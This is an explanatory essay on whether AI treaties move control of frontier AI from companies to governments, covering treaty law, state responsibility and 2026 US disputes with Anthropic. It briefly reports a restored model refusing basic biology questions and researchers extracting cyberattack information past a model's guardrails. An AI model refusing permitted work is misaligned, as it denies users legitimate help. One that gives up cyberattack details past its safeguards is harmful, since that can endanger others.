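# Do international AI treaties necessarily shift control of frontier AI from firms to states?

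## What does it mean for a firm or a state to control frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the largest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Private companies train nearly all of them, so a treaty on frontier AI would be an agreement between governments about an industry they mostly do not own. One argument is that such a treaty could only work if governments first brought the companies under their control, by licensing, monitoring or absorbing them. Whether that follows depends largely on what "control" means. A government that reads a company's safety reports controls it in a loose sense, but has much less power over it than a government that runs its data centres.

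### Who builds frontier AI, and what a developer decides

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 (91.6 per cent) to industry and one to academia. American organisations produced 50 notable models, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. These counts come from a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, and many of the models it classes as "notable" are well short of the frontier.

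Fewer developers work at the frontier itself, mainly because of cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a single frontier training run then cost $10 million to $100 million, with hardware costs spread over time, and would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held. He concluded that international rules could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. His figures are two years old, and he acknowledges that his argument is weaker if better algorithms make training much cheaper.

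A frontier developer is any organisation, public or private, that trains frontier AI. It could be a government ministry, because nothing about the technology requires a company to build it.

A developer decides how large a model to train, on what data, and with how much compute (the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in operations). It also decides whether and when to release the model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it. Many developers therefore keep the weights and sell access. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI sorted by type of release, 45 reached users through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model without receiving it. The next most common choice was to publish the weights for anyone to download and alter, which leaves the developer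 with little practical say over who uses the model or for what.

A developer that keeps control of its model weights can choose its customers and set terms for them. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release and offered it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. It also supplied its Claude models to the US government but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. That dispute was about the terms of access, not who owned Anthropic.

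Revenue is a separate matter again, and it can go to people who make none of these decisions. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is a good example of how far the powers can come apart. Under the terms of October 2025, Microsoft (2025) kept rights over OpenAI's model weights and over the code that runs the finished models, while its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would lapse by the end of 2030 at the latest. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended deal the following April:

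- Its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, but OpenAI may now license them to others.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.
- OpenAI may serve its products from any company's cloud, though they normally ship first on Microsoft's.

OpenAI trains the models, Microsoft holds rights in them, and both earn money from them. Which company controls the models therefore depends on which power over them is meant.

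Investors further complicate the question of who controls frontier AI. *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (The National, 2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, took part in Anthropic's recent $65 billion funding round. Anthropic also plans, if its shareholders approve, to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund for public benefit, with a further 2 per cent possible each time the company's value rises by half. The terms the newspaper describes concern who gains from the company's growth and do not change who decides what to train and release.

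### Five degrees of state control

A state can intervene in any of these decisions, lightly or heavily. The Cairo Review essay is therefore wary of the word "nationalisation", which can hide the more precise questions of who has custody of a system, who may release it and who has the final say over its use. Formal seizure of a company is only the most extreme form of intervention. Five degrees of state control cover most of the range.

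| Degree | What the state has | Everyday example | A possible version for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | It sets conditions in advance and punishes breaches afterwards | Food hygiene rules: a café must keep its fridge cold enough, but asks nobody before it changes the menu | A law on how securely developers must store model weights |
| Monitoring | It has a right to information about what the firm does, or to inspect it | Bank reporting: banks send a supervisor regular figures on their capital and loans | A duty to notify a regulator of large training runs |
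| Licensing | The firm needs its permission before it trains, releases or exports a system | Drug approval: a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator agrees | A regulator's consent before a developer releases a model |
| Custody | It holds the models or sites and decides on their use, whoever owns them | A factory that the government has seized and now directs | Weights in a government facility, under officials' orders |
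| Ownership | It holds the firm or its assets, wholly or in part | A state railway | A public shareholding in a developer |

Most industries are subject to several of these degrees of control at once. Banks, for example, file reports and also need a licence to open. A state may also have different degrees of control over different decisions. It might license the export of weights while knowing almost nothing about training.

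Monitoring can also turn into licensing over time. In Belfield's plan for national regulation, companies start by notifying the government of a planned frontier training run. Notification could grow into a compulsory risk assessment, and eventually into a requirement for advance approval. Licensing gives a regulator a veto if it can refuse applications on broad safety grounds, but little more than a record of applications if it must approve every complete one.

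Custody is probably the least familiar of the five, and British Steel is a recent case. In April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law that let ministers direct operations at the company's Scunthorpe plant, where its Chinese owner, Jingye, had planned to shut the blast furnaces. According to UKPOL, a British politics site, the business secretary made clear that Jingye still owned the plant. For fifteen months the state had the power to direct a steelworks it did not own. Ministers could not agree a sale on acceptable terms, according to the UK government's *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*, and Logistics Manager's *British Steel brought into public ownership* (2026) reports that the state took ownership on 16 July 2026.

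Something similar could happen in AI without any change of owner. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines what a single government-run AI programme would need, points out that a government that monopolised the computing resources needed for frontier training could in effect ban it everywhere else. The companies would remain private but could no longer train frontier models.

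A state can also own part of a firm without directing it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel describing the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with the board in most cases. These terms give the state less formal insight into Intel than a bank supervisor has into a bank. The stake may still have effects beyond its formal terms, since some analysts wondered whether companies seeking the president's favour would now buy more Intel chips. Such arrangements are no longer rare in the United States. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals since the start of Trump's second term and puts the Intel stake at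 9.9 per cent.

Governments may take stakes in AI developers next. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a transfer of 5 per cent of the equity in leading AI companies to US sovereign funds. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues for a limited public stake and suggests that the government could hold small, non-voting stakes without running the companies. That seems right about the shares themselves, since a non-voting 5 per cent holding would transfer revenue to the state and little else.

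A state need not, then, move through the five degrees in order. Britain directed a steelworks before it owned one, and Washington bought a stake in Intel without asking to direct the company. The Cairo Review does expect Washington to move in sequence from visibility to conditional permission to closer operational ties, with outright seizure only if those fail or a crisis comes. That may be the most likely path for AI companies.

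### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind the states that agree to them. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general law on the subject, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force (article 2), so companies are not parties. Parties must perform every treaty in force in good faith (article 26) and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (article 27). The one narrow exception is for a state whose consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties (article 46).

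Suppose several states agree that nobody on their territory may train a model above some amount of compute without notifying a common body. Once the treaty is in force, each state owes the others either that result or, if the text requires only due diligence, reasonable efforts to achieve it. A developer in one of those states usually has no duty to notify until its own state passes implementing law, the domestic law that makes firms and citizens do what a treaty requires. If parliament refuses to pass that law, the state breaches the treaty and cannot cite the refusal as a defence, but the developer can lawfully keep training without notifying the body.

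Countries differ in how much of this second step they need. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. The Dutch constitution gives direct effect to treaty provisions that are binding on everyone. In American law, some treaty commitments take effect by themselves and others do not. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the latter are not enforceable domestic law until Congress acts. Sometimes no new legislation is needed because a suitable statute already exists.

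Belfield's international scheme follows this two-step pattern. National regulators would oversee the companies, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor the national regimes. States without a certified regime could not import advanced AI chips. A developer would answer first to its own government, which would answer to the agency.

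A minority of treaties give rights or duties directly to private parties. Investment treaties commonly let a foreign company bring a claim against the host state before an arbitration tribunal. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes individuals criminally responsible for genocide and war crimes. The founding treaties of what is now the European Union go furthest. In 1963 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos, that private parties could rely on treaty provisions before national courts. The treaty's ban on cartels also applies directly to companies. All of these treaties depend on courts or tribunals that get their authority from states. A treaty that placed duties directly on AI developers would not need national implementing law, but it would still need a public body to enforce those duties.

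### What counts as a shift

Control shifts from a firm to a state when, because of a treaty, the state has more control over one of the firm's decisions than it would otherwise have had. This should be assessed separately for each decision. For example, a treaty that gave governments a veto over model releases but left revenue and ownership untouched would shift a large degree of control over releases and none over revenue or ownership.

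How much control shifts also matters. Rules narrow a firm's choices and monitoring exposes them, but the firm still chooses. Under licensing, the state can refuse what the firm proposes. Custody transfers the decision to the state. The effect of ownership depends on the rights that come with the shares.

Some treaties would fit this scheme awkwardly. If states banned everyone, including themselves, from training runs above a certain size, developers would lose a choice that no government had gained. States would still be setting rules for firms, but it would be odd to say that the power to train had passed to them. A treaty could also give a decision to an international body, in which case the firm would lose control and its home state might lose some too.

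The phrase "would not otherwise have held" is important because it sets the baseline. States already use a range of powers over frontier developers, so a treaty that obliged a government to demand safety reports it already demands would shift no control away from the firm. It would instead constrain the government, since repealing the reporting law would now break a promise to other states.

Today's position is also an imperfect baseline for measuring a treaty's effect, because it is already changing. The Cairo Review predicts that American developers will stay private but operate more and more like regulated strategic infrastructure, with or without a treaty. If so, a before-and-after comparison would attribute to a treaty state control that would have developed anyway. The essay also raises the possibility that a governance framework including China would give both governments an alternative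 to concluding that unilateral state control is the only safe path. A treaty could then leave developers with more independence than they would otherwise have had. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, any estimate of the shift is partly a guess about what governments would have done on their own.

Treaties do not necessarily shift control of frontier AI to states if even one workable treaty could leave the main decisions with developers. That treaty would have to seriously constrain frontier development, however, because an agreement to hold an annual conference would leave control where it is and prove very little.

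## How does the argument get from a treaty to state control?

The argument that a serious AI treaty must end in state control has five steps:

1. A treaty binds states, and private developers are not parties to it.
2. Each state party therefore has to answer to the others for what the developers on its territory do.
3. To answer for them it has to know what they are doing, so it needs monitoring.
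4. Knowing about a forbidden training run is little use to a government that cannot prevent it, so it also needs licensing.
5. If the limits are tight and the parties are rivals, a single breach could wreck the agreement. No government would let that depend on a company's good behaviour, so it takes custody of the models or the data centres.

Treaties bind states under settled law, but the step from there to state custody of frontier AI is a guess about how nervous governments behave. Even a binding treaty need not require state control, because it can let its parties choose how to comply. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay in the American law and security journal Lawfare, quote the Council of Europe's convention on AI, whose parties promise to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". A state whose laws already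 meet the convention's requirements can keep them.

### Does a state answer for its companies?

Under the general law, a state does not usually answer for what a private company does. The standard statement of that law is a set of articles that the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. A state commits an international wrong when the conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations (article 2). What ministries, armies and other state organs do always counts (article 4). Private conduct counts only in special cases, and three of them could matter for developers:

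- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that role. A private auditor with statutory power to approve other companies' models might qualify. A developer training a model to sell does not.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in the conduct at issue.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. A government that defended a forbidden training run and took the resulting model for itself might come under this article.

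"Control" in article 8 is narrower than in ordinary speech. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels it backed in Nicaragua, but found that their general dependence on that support did not make their acts American. A war crimes tribunal later accepted a looser test, "overall control", in the Tadić case, but even this required more than money and equipment. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding individual criminal guilt, not state responsibility. Under either test, defence contracts, cheap electricity or a minority shareholding would probably not make a developer's training run an act of the state.

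A state is still responsible for its own failure to act. The International Court of Justice applied this idea to private polluters in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the court said a state may be responsible if it fails to exercise due diligence "by not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private emissions. The court also read the Paris Agreement as requiring domestic measures that reach private actors, as Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains. According to Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of states to safeguard the climate* (2025), the agreement requires states to exercise due diligence in taking measures and to make their best efforts to achieve what they have pledged, but not to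 guarantee success.

Lawyers call this a duty of conduct. A duty of result is much stricter. Suppose a developer splits a forbidden training run across several rented data centres and hides it from the regulator. Under a duty of conduct, a government that had passed a sound law, inspected sensibly and prosecuted the company would have met its obligation. Under a duty of result, it would be in breach however hard it had tried. Article 14 of the Commission's articles provides that when a state must prevent an event, the breach occurs when the event does. Lawyers still usually read duties of prevention as duties of conduct, so states that wanted to guarantee the outcome would need to write that clearly into the treaty. The main excuse for failing to meet a duty of result would be force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performance materially impossible (article 23),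 and a company's deceit would rarely qualify.

A treaty can also depart from the general rule, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does by making states responsible for private space activities. The second step therefore depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty requires due diligence, states must adopt rules and make a real effort to enforce them. If states promise a result, each government bears the risk of every developer's misconduct, which gives it a strong reason to take more control.

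Due diligence could still be a demanding standard. The seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held in 2011 that the standard rises with the risk of the activity. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, compared with the millions of sources that emit greenhouse gases, so a government could reasonably be expected to watch each company closely. If a training run threatened mass death, a court might well find that due diligence required the government to approve it in advance.

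The law of state responsibility also gives governments a reason not to run AI laboratories themselves. If a government runs a laboratory through its own officials, their actions count as the state's, even when they disobey orders (article 7). An official who secretly trained a forbidden model would put the state in breach of a treaty limit, whereas a private employee who did the same might not. I doubt this would matter much to a government frightened of a rival's AI, but it directly undermines the idea that a state must run a developer to answer for it.

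### From knowing to stopping to holding

The need for monitoring follows fairly easily. The International Court of Justice has held that due diligence includes some vigilance in enforcing rules, so a state cannot pass a law and then ignore whether it is obeyed. But the state can get the information it needs from outside the developer. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, sets out a draft treaty based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. He says that one widely used AI chip draws about as much power as an average home, which makes a data centre with 50,000 of them hard to hide. He is less sure about finding small sites.

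McBride and Thierer expect monitoring to go much deeper. They think states would probably need access to the models, datasets and proprietary code, which companies and governments would be very unlikely to grant. The disagreement is partly about what a treaty would limit. Outsiders can estimate how much compute a site could supply, but they cannot tell from its electricity use whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it behaves as its makers or society intend. McBride and Thierer are mainly discussing agreements about alignment.

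The step from monitoring to licensing is weaker. A government can use court orders, seizures and criminal penalties to stop conduct without requiring advance approval. Punishing AI developers afterwards works badly because nobody can recall leaked model weights, so a government would want to act before or during a training run. But a flat ban needs no licences. Scher's draft, for example, would ban large training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. Licensing becomes necessary when a treaty allows dangerous work under certain conditions and somebody has to judge whether a developer has met them.

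Custody is the largest jump in the argument, although tight limits do make it more attractive. In an invented example where five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in any year, the chance of at least one breach is about 10 per cent in a year and about 64 per cent over a decade. That risk might be acceptable if the treaty could survive a few breaches, but if one breach would end it, governments would look for a way to reduce the risk.

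The history of arms control gives the argument some support. Scher points out that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, while large companies build most AI. The American and Soviet arms agreements could therefore limit weapons the two governments already held. An AI treaty with equally tight limits would have to reach into private businesses, where methods designed for missile silos might not work. Scher treats this as a difficulty and does not conclude that governments should take over the developers.

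However, custody only solves the problem of a company that defies its government. Rivals also worry about a company that cooperates with its government to cheat, and a government that holds the models is better placed to do that. McBride and Thierer themselves argue that states break their legal commitments when their security is threatened. If they are right, custody by either Washington or Beijing would do little to reassure the other. Each also tends to read the other's closer ties with its AI companies as militarisation, according to the Cairo Review, so taking custody could easily alarm a rival instead of reassuring it.

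Scher's draft suggests a possible middle way. Countries would move their AI chips into facilities that an international agency could monitor, with a threshold of roughly eight advanced chips, worth $200,000 to $300,000. The agency would check that nobody used them for banned training, while other work, such as running existing models, could continue. A government that decides where a company must keep its chips goes well beyond ordinary licensing. But the company could still own the chips and choose among the permitted uses, so this need not amount to custody by its home state.

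### Four meanings of "necessarily"

People who claim that a treaty necessarily leads to state control could mean four different things, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Sense | The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By logic | Nobody could even describe a treaty that constrains frontier AI without giving states more control over developers | One coherent description of such a treaty |
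| By law | International law obliges every state party to take a particular degree of control | A treaty on private conduct that lets its parties use lighter means |
| In practice | Without that control, developers would break the treaty or rivals would not trust it | A treaty with tight limits on a private industry that worked for years under lighter control |
| By political pressure | Joining a treaty leads governments to take more control than they otherwise would, even if they do not need it | Similar countries inside and outside a treaty whose control grew at the same pace |

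An international AI treaty does not logically have to shift control from firms to states. Governments could promise one another never to buy or use a model trained above some limit. Developers would lose important customers, but no government would gain a say over training. A treaty could also forbid its members from taking over developers. The practical objection is that such treaties might be too weak to do much good.

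The legal claim holds only for the lighter degrees of state control. A treaty that requires due diligence over private developers obliges states to set rules and do some monitoring, which existing domestic law may already provide for. Licensing becomes a legal duty if the treaty requires it or if the risk is high enough to make anything less unreasonable. The general law of state responsibility does not require state custody or ownership.

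The remaining two claims are about how developers and governments behave, and they could usually hold without always holding. One successful treaty with light control would refute the claim that custody is always needed, but it would not show that the next treaty could succeed without it. The claim about political pressure is even harder to test, because that requires a comparison with countries that faced the same danger and did not join.

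### Who makes the argument?

None of the writers discussed here defends all five steps. McBride and Thierer accept something close to the third step, that monitoring would need deep access, and conclude that treaties would fail because nobody would grant it. Their main fear is that the United States would restrict itself while illiberal states ignored the rules. They come nearest to the full argument when they ask what would happen if other countries pressed the United States to give up some First Amendment protection against government control of speech in the name of AI alignment. That would lead from a treaty to state control over what models may output, but they raise it only as a worry and do not trace the steps.

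Adam Thierer, who co-wrote that essay, returned to state control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (public equity stakes or profit-sharing deals). He lists global bans on AI development alongside nationalisation as extreme proposals that gained ground after ChatGPT appeared, and says nationalisation gained ground again after Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model. He does not claim that a global ban would cause nationalisation.

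Other writers use "soft nationalisation" more broadly. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI laboratories, applies the term to powers ranging from reporting rules to seats on company boards. It predicts that Washington will combine these powers as national-security worries grow and will take full ownership only as a last resort. The essay sketches three scenarios, none of which begins with a treaty: foreign states lure away researchers, China gains a lead in autonomous weapons, and a biotech company's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further and calls for public ownership, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

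In the best-known prediction of state control, the state takes control first, which makes a treaty possible. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government programme to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected something short of literal nationalisation, in which companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge. His reasons were Chinese espionage, the danger of leaving such power to chief executives, and the difficulty of making the systems safe. Washington would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects, and would enforce the bargain if necessary.

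The idea soon reached Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, but warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure. By the end of November 2026, the big laboratories had not merged. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 executive order that rejected licensing and offered developers a voluntary 30-day channel for showing models to the government before release. The companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House in September. The period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has not ended, and he was right that officials would become more involved, but so far Washington has mostly sought access to the models, not control of their development.

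### Could the danger explain both?

Perhaps a treaty and state control would appear together because the same fear produces both. Governments negotiate over a technology when they think it could do great harm across borders, and for the same reason they want their own officials closely involved with it. If a government signed a treaty and took over a developer a year later, an observer might blame the treaty even though an alarming new model had prompted both.

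Treaties and state custody of AI developers could tend to occur together even if treaties had no effect on custody, because a serious AI scare could lead to both. Suppose that such a scare happens in half of possible futures. After a scare, governments agree a treaty 40 per cent of the time and take custody of developers 50 per cent of the time. Without a scare, each happens 5 per cent of the time. Even if the treaty has no effect on custody, custody would occur in 45 per cent of the futures with a treaty and 22 per cent of those without one. These numbers are invented, but any strong enough common cause would create a similar gap.

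Events in 2026 fit this explanation quite well. According to The Cairo Review, the risks around the Mythos model drove Washington towards closer oversight of AI companies, and the model was also the main reason the United States and China were considering a dialogue at the Beijing summit in May. On 30 November, according to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. On the same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Both men were responding to the risk that AI could escape human control, although only Hassabis was backing an international agreement.

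State control has also grown where no treaty required it. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the American executive can already keep a model off the market with little justification and no specific statute. A 2026 opinion piece in UN Today described governments considering soft nationalisation while a comprehensive treaty looked unrealistic. This is what one would expect if fear, more than treaties, were driving state control. But the record is short and mostly from one country, and it cannot show what a binding treaty would have added.

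If treaties cause state control, it should grow faster in countries that join than in similar countries that stay out, and it should grow after they join. Timing alone could mislead, though, because a government that expects to sign may start licensing its developers early so that it has something to offer. The treaty might then be partly responsible for control that came before it.

The common-cause explanation matters more to a government than to a developer. A developer can treat a coming treaty as a warning sign of state control whatever the cause, but a government deciding whether to sign needs to know what signing would change. If the common cause explains everything, refusing to sign would not keep developers free of state control. Refusing might even bring more of it if, as the Cairo Review suggests, talks with China could reduce the pressure for unilateral control.

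A treaty could still prolong state control that it played no part in creating. A government that took emergency powers over developers during a scare could give them up when the public lost interest, unless it had by then promised other states to keep them.

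## How much control do states already hold without a treaty?

Between February and July 2026, the American government told its agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with one frontier developer, pushed that developer into withdrawing two models, and influenced when a rival released its own. It did this without a treaty or a new act of Congress. The European Union acted more slowly, by passing a statute. Any estimate of how much control a treaty would shift has to start from these powers and the limits courts have put on them.

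### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. Far fewer customers had Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's guardrails blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, researchers at Amazon still got information from the model about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that any sufficiently capable model, including its older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same vulnerability.

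On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

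The order did not explicitly restrict American customers, but it covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This is difficult for a software company to enforce. If a bank in Ohio has built Fable 5 into its internal tools, for example, Anthropic cannot easily tell whether a request from the bank's account came from an American, a Canadian on a work visa, or an automated agent acting for an office in Mumbai. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers point out that compliance would have to cover these indirect routes as well as ordinary logins. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

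The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, and that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress". On 30 June the department lifted all the controls, according to a company notice reposted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had added guardrails that block some cybersecurity queries and pass them to Opus 4.8. Lutnick also wrote that the company was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. Some users soon complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

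For almost three weeks, the state had a licensing power over two finished models. Anthropic still owned them and held the weights, but it needed the government's consent to resume selling them. The government also obtained changes to the product, so its power went beyond approving or refusing sales. The order applied inside the company too, where foreign staff could not use Anthropic's best models in their own work, but it did not forbid Anthropic to train another model.

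Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to how the government used this power. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, they argue that Washington is patching together controls from laws written for other purposes, and that informal negotiations settled the matter. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than ordinary rule-making. Another developer could not have learned from the Fable 5 bargain what it had to do to avoid the same order.

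Courts give companies limited protection against export controls. The Commerce Department's export powers rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers, but it will struggle to win by showing that the order was unreasonable.

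### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had much more success in court against the Pentagon. They disagreed over the company's refusal to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August.

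American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of the restrictions.

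On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

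The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act in a lighter form, to make AI developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. That monitoring power lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hegseth's proposed use would have gone much further, close to custody, because the government would have decided how to use a model that Anthropic had refused to supply on those terms. It is far from clear that the act allows this. Officials normally use it to give the government priority in buying something a company already sells, and Anthropic did not sell an unrestricted Claude. Hegseth chose the other threat, so no court had to decide whether the act applied.

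On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban was the most drastic measure, because Amazon and Google both hold military cloud contracts and Anthropic trains its models on their chips. The government could have used its power over purchasing to stop a private company from building models.

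Anthropic received the designation letter on 4 March. That same morning, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had also relied on a second procurement statute, and challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. In April, the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, giving more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during an armed conflict than to one company's financial losses.

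Lin's August judgment went in Anthropic's favour on nearly every claim, on several separate grounds:

- The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which breached the First Amendment.
- It had given the company no chance to respond before imposing the penalties, which breached the Fifth Amendment.
- The statute Hegseth used, known as section 3252, deals with the risk that an adversary will sabotage sensitive military systems. It does not allow him to bar contractors from unrelated business with a supplier, or to exclude a company from other agencies.
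- The Pentagon had to consider less intrusive measures first, and nothing in its record showed that it had.

By then, undisputed evidence had contradicted the government's claim that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what officers ask it. The usage policy was only a promise in a contract. In practice, the Pentagon and its contractors already had something close to custody of their copy of Claude, and the dispute was over whether a private company could attach conditions to its use.

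The judgment leaves the government considerable discretion. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and rejected Anthropic's broader claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also dealt only with section 3252, so it did not resolve the designation before the Washington court. Still, the judgment limits state control, because a government that wants to direct a developer in peacetime will usually need a statute that covers what it wants to do, and it cannot use its contracts to silence a critic.

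### Previews, a voluntary accord and talk of shares

Washington also has influence over developers that depends on their cooperation. The main federal arrangement for pre-release testing is the voluntary channel in the June executive order, though it is unclear how voluntary it is in practice. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as going through a "government-mandated preview" before their wider release in July, while Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI would have had good reason to agree to a mandate or a request, because Commerce had just suspended a competitor's product. The order creates a weak form of monitoring, but the threat of export controls can make it more like licensing.

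On 29 September six technology chiefs, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and other outlets describe commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so it falls short even of rule-setting, which needs a penalty for breach. The Federal Trade Commission might provide one indirectly, since it can pursue companies that deceive consumers and could act against a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the commitments. But a developer that withdrew from the accord would probably face no legal consequence.

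Federal shareholdings in frontier developers are still only being discussed. The 5 per cent transfer that Altman reportedly suggested would give Washington little control. In 2025, by contrast, Washington took a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share pays nothing but lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving production abroad. On the five degrees this is formally ownership, though it works like licensing. A golden share that let the government veto a frontier developer's releases would matter far more than 5 per cent of the developer's profits, and neither would need a treaty.

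Anthropic's stock-market listing in mid-November, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes as the largest in history, makes it easier for a public fund with money from Congress to acquire a passive stake. The fund can now buy shares as any investor would, but it cannot get a veto that way.

### What the European Union can do

The EU has the clearest legal powers over frontier models among Western governments. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

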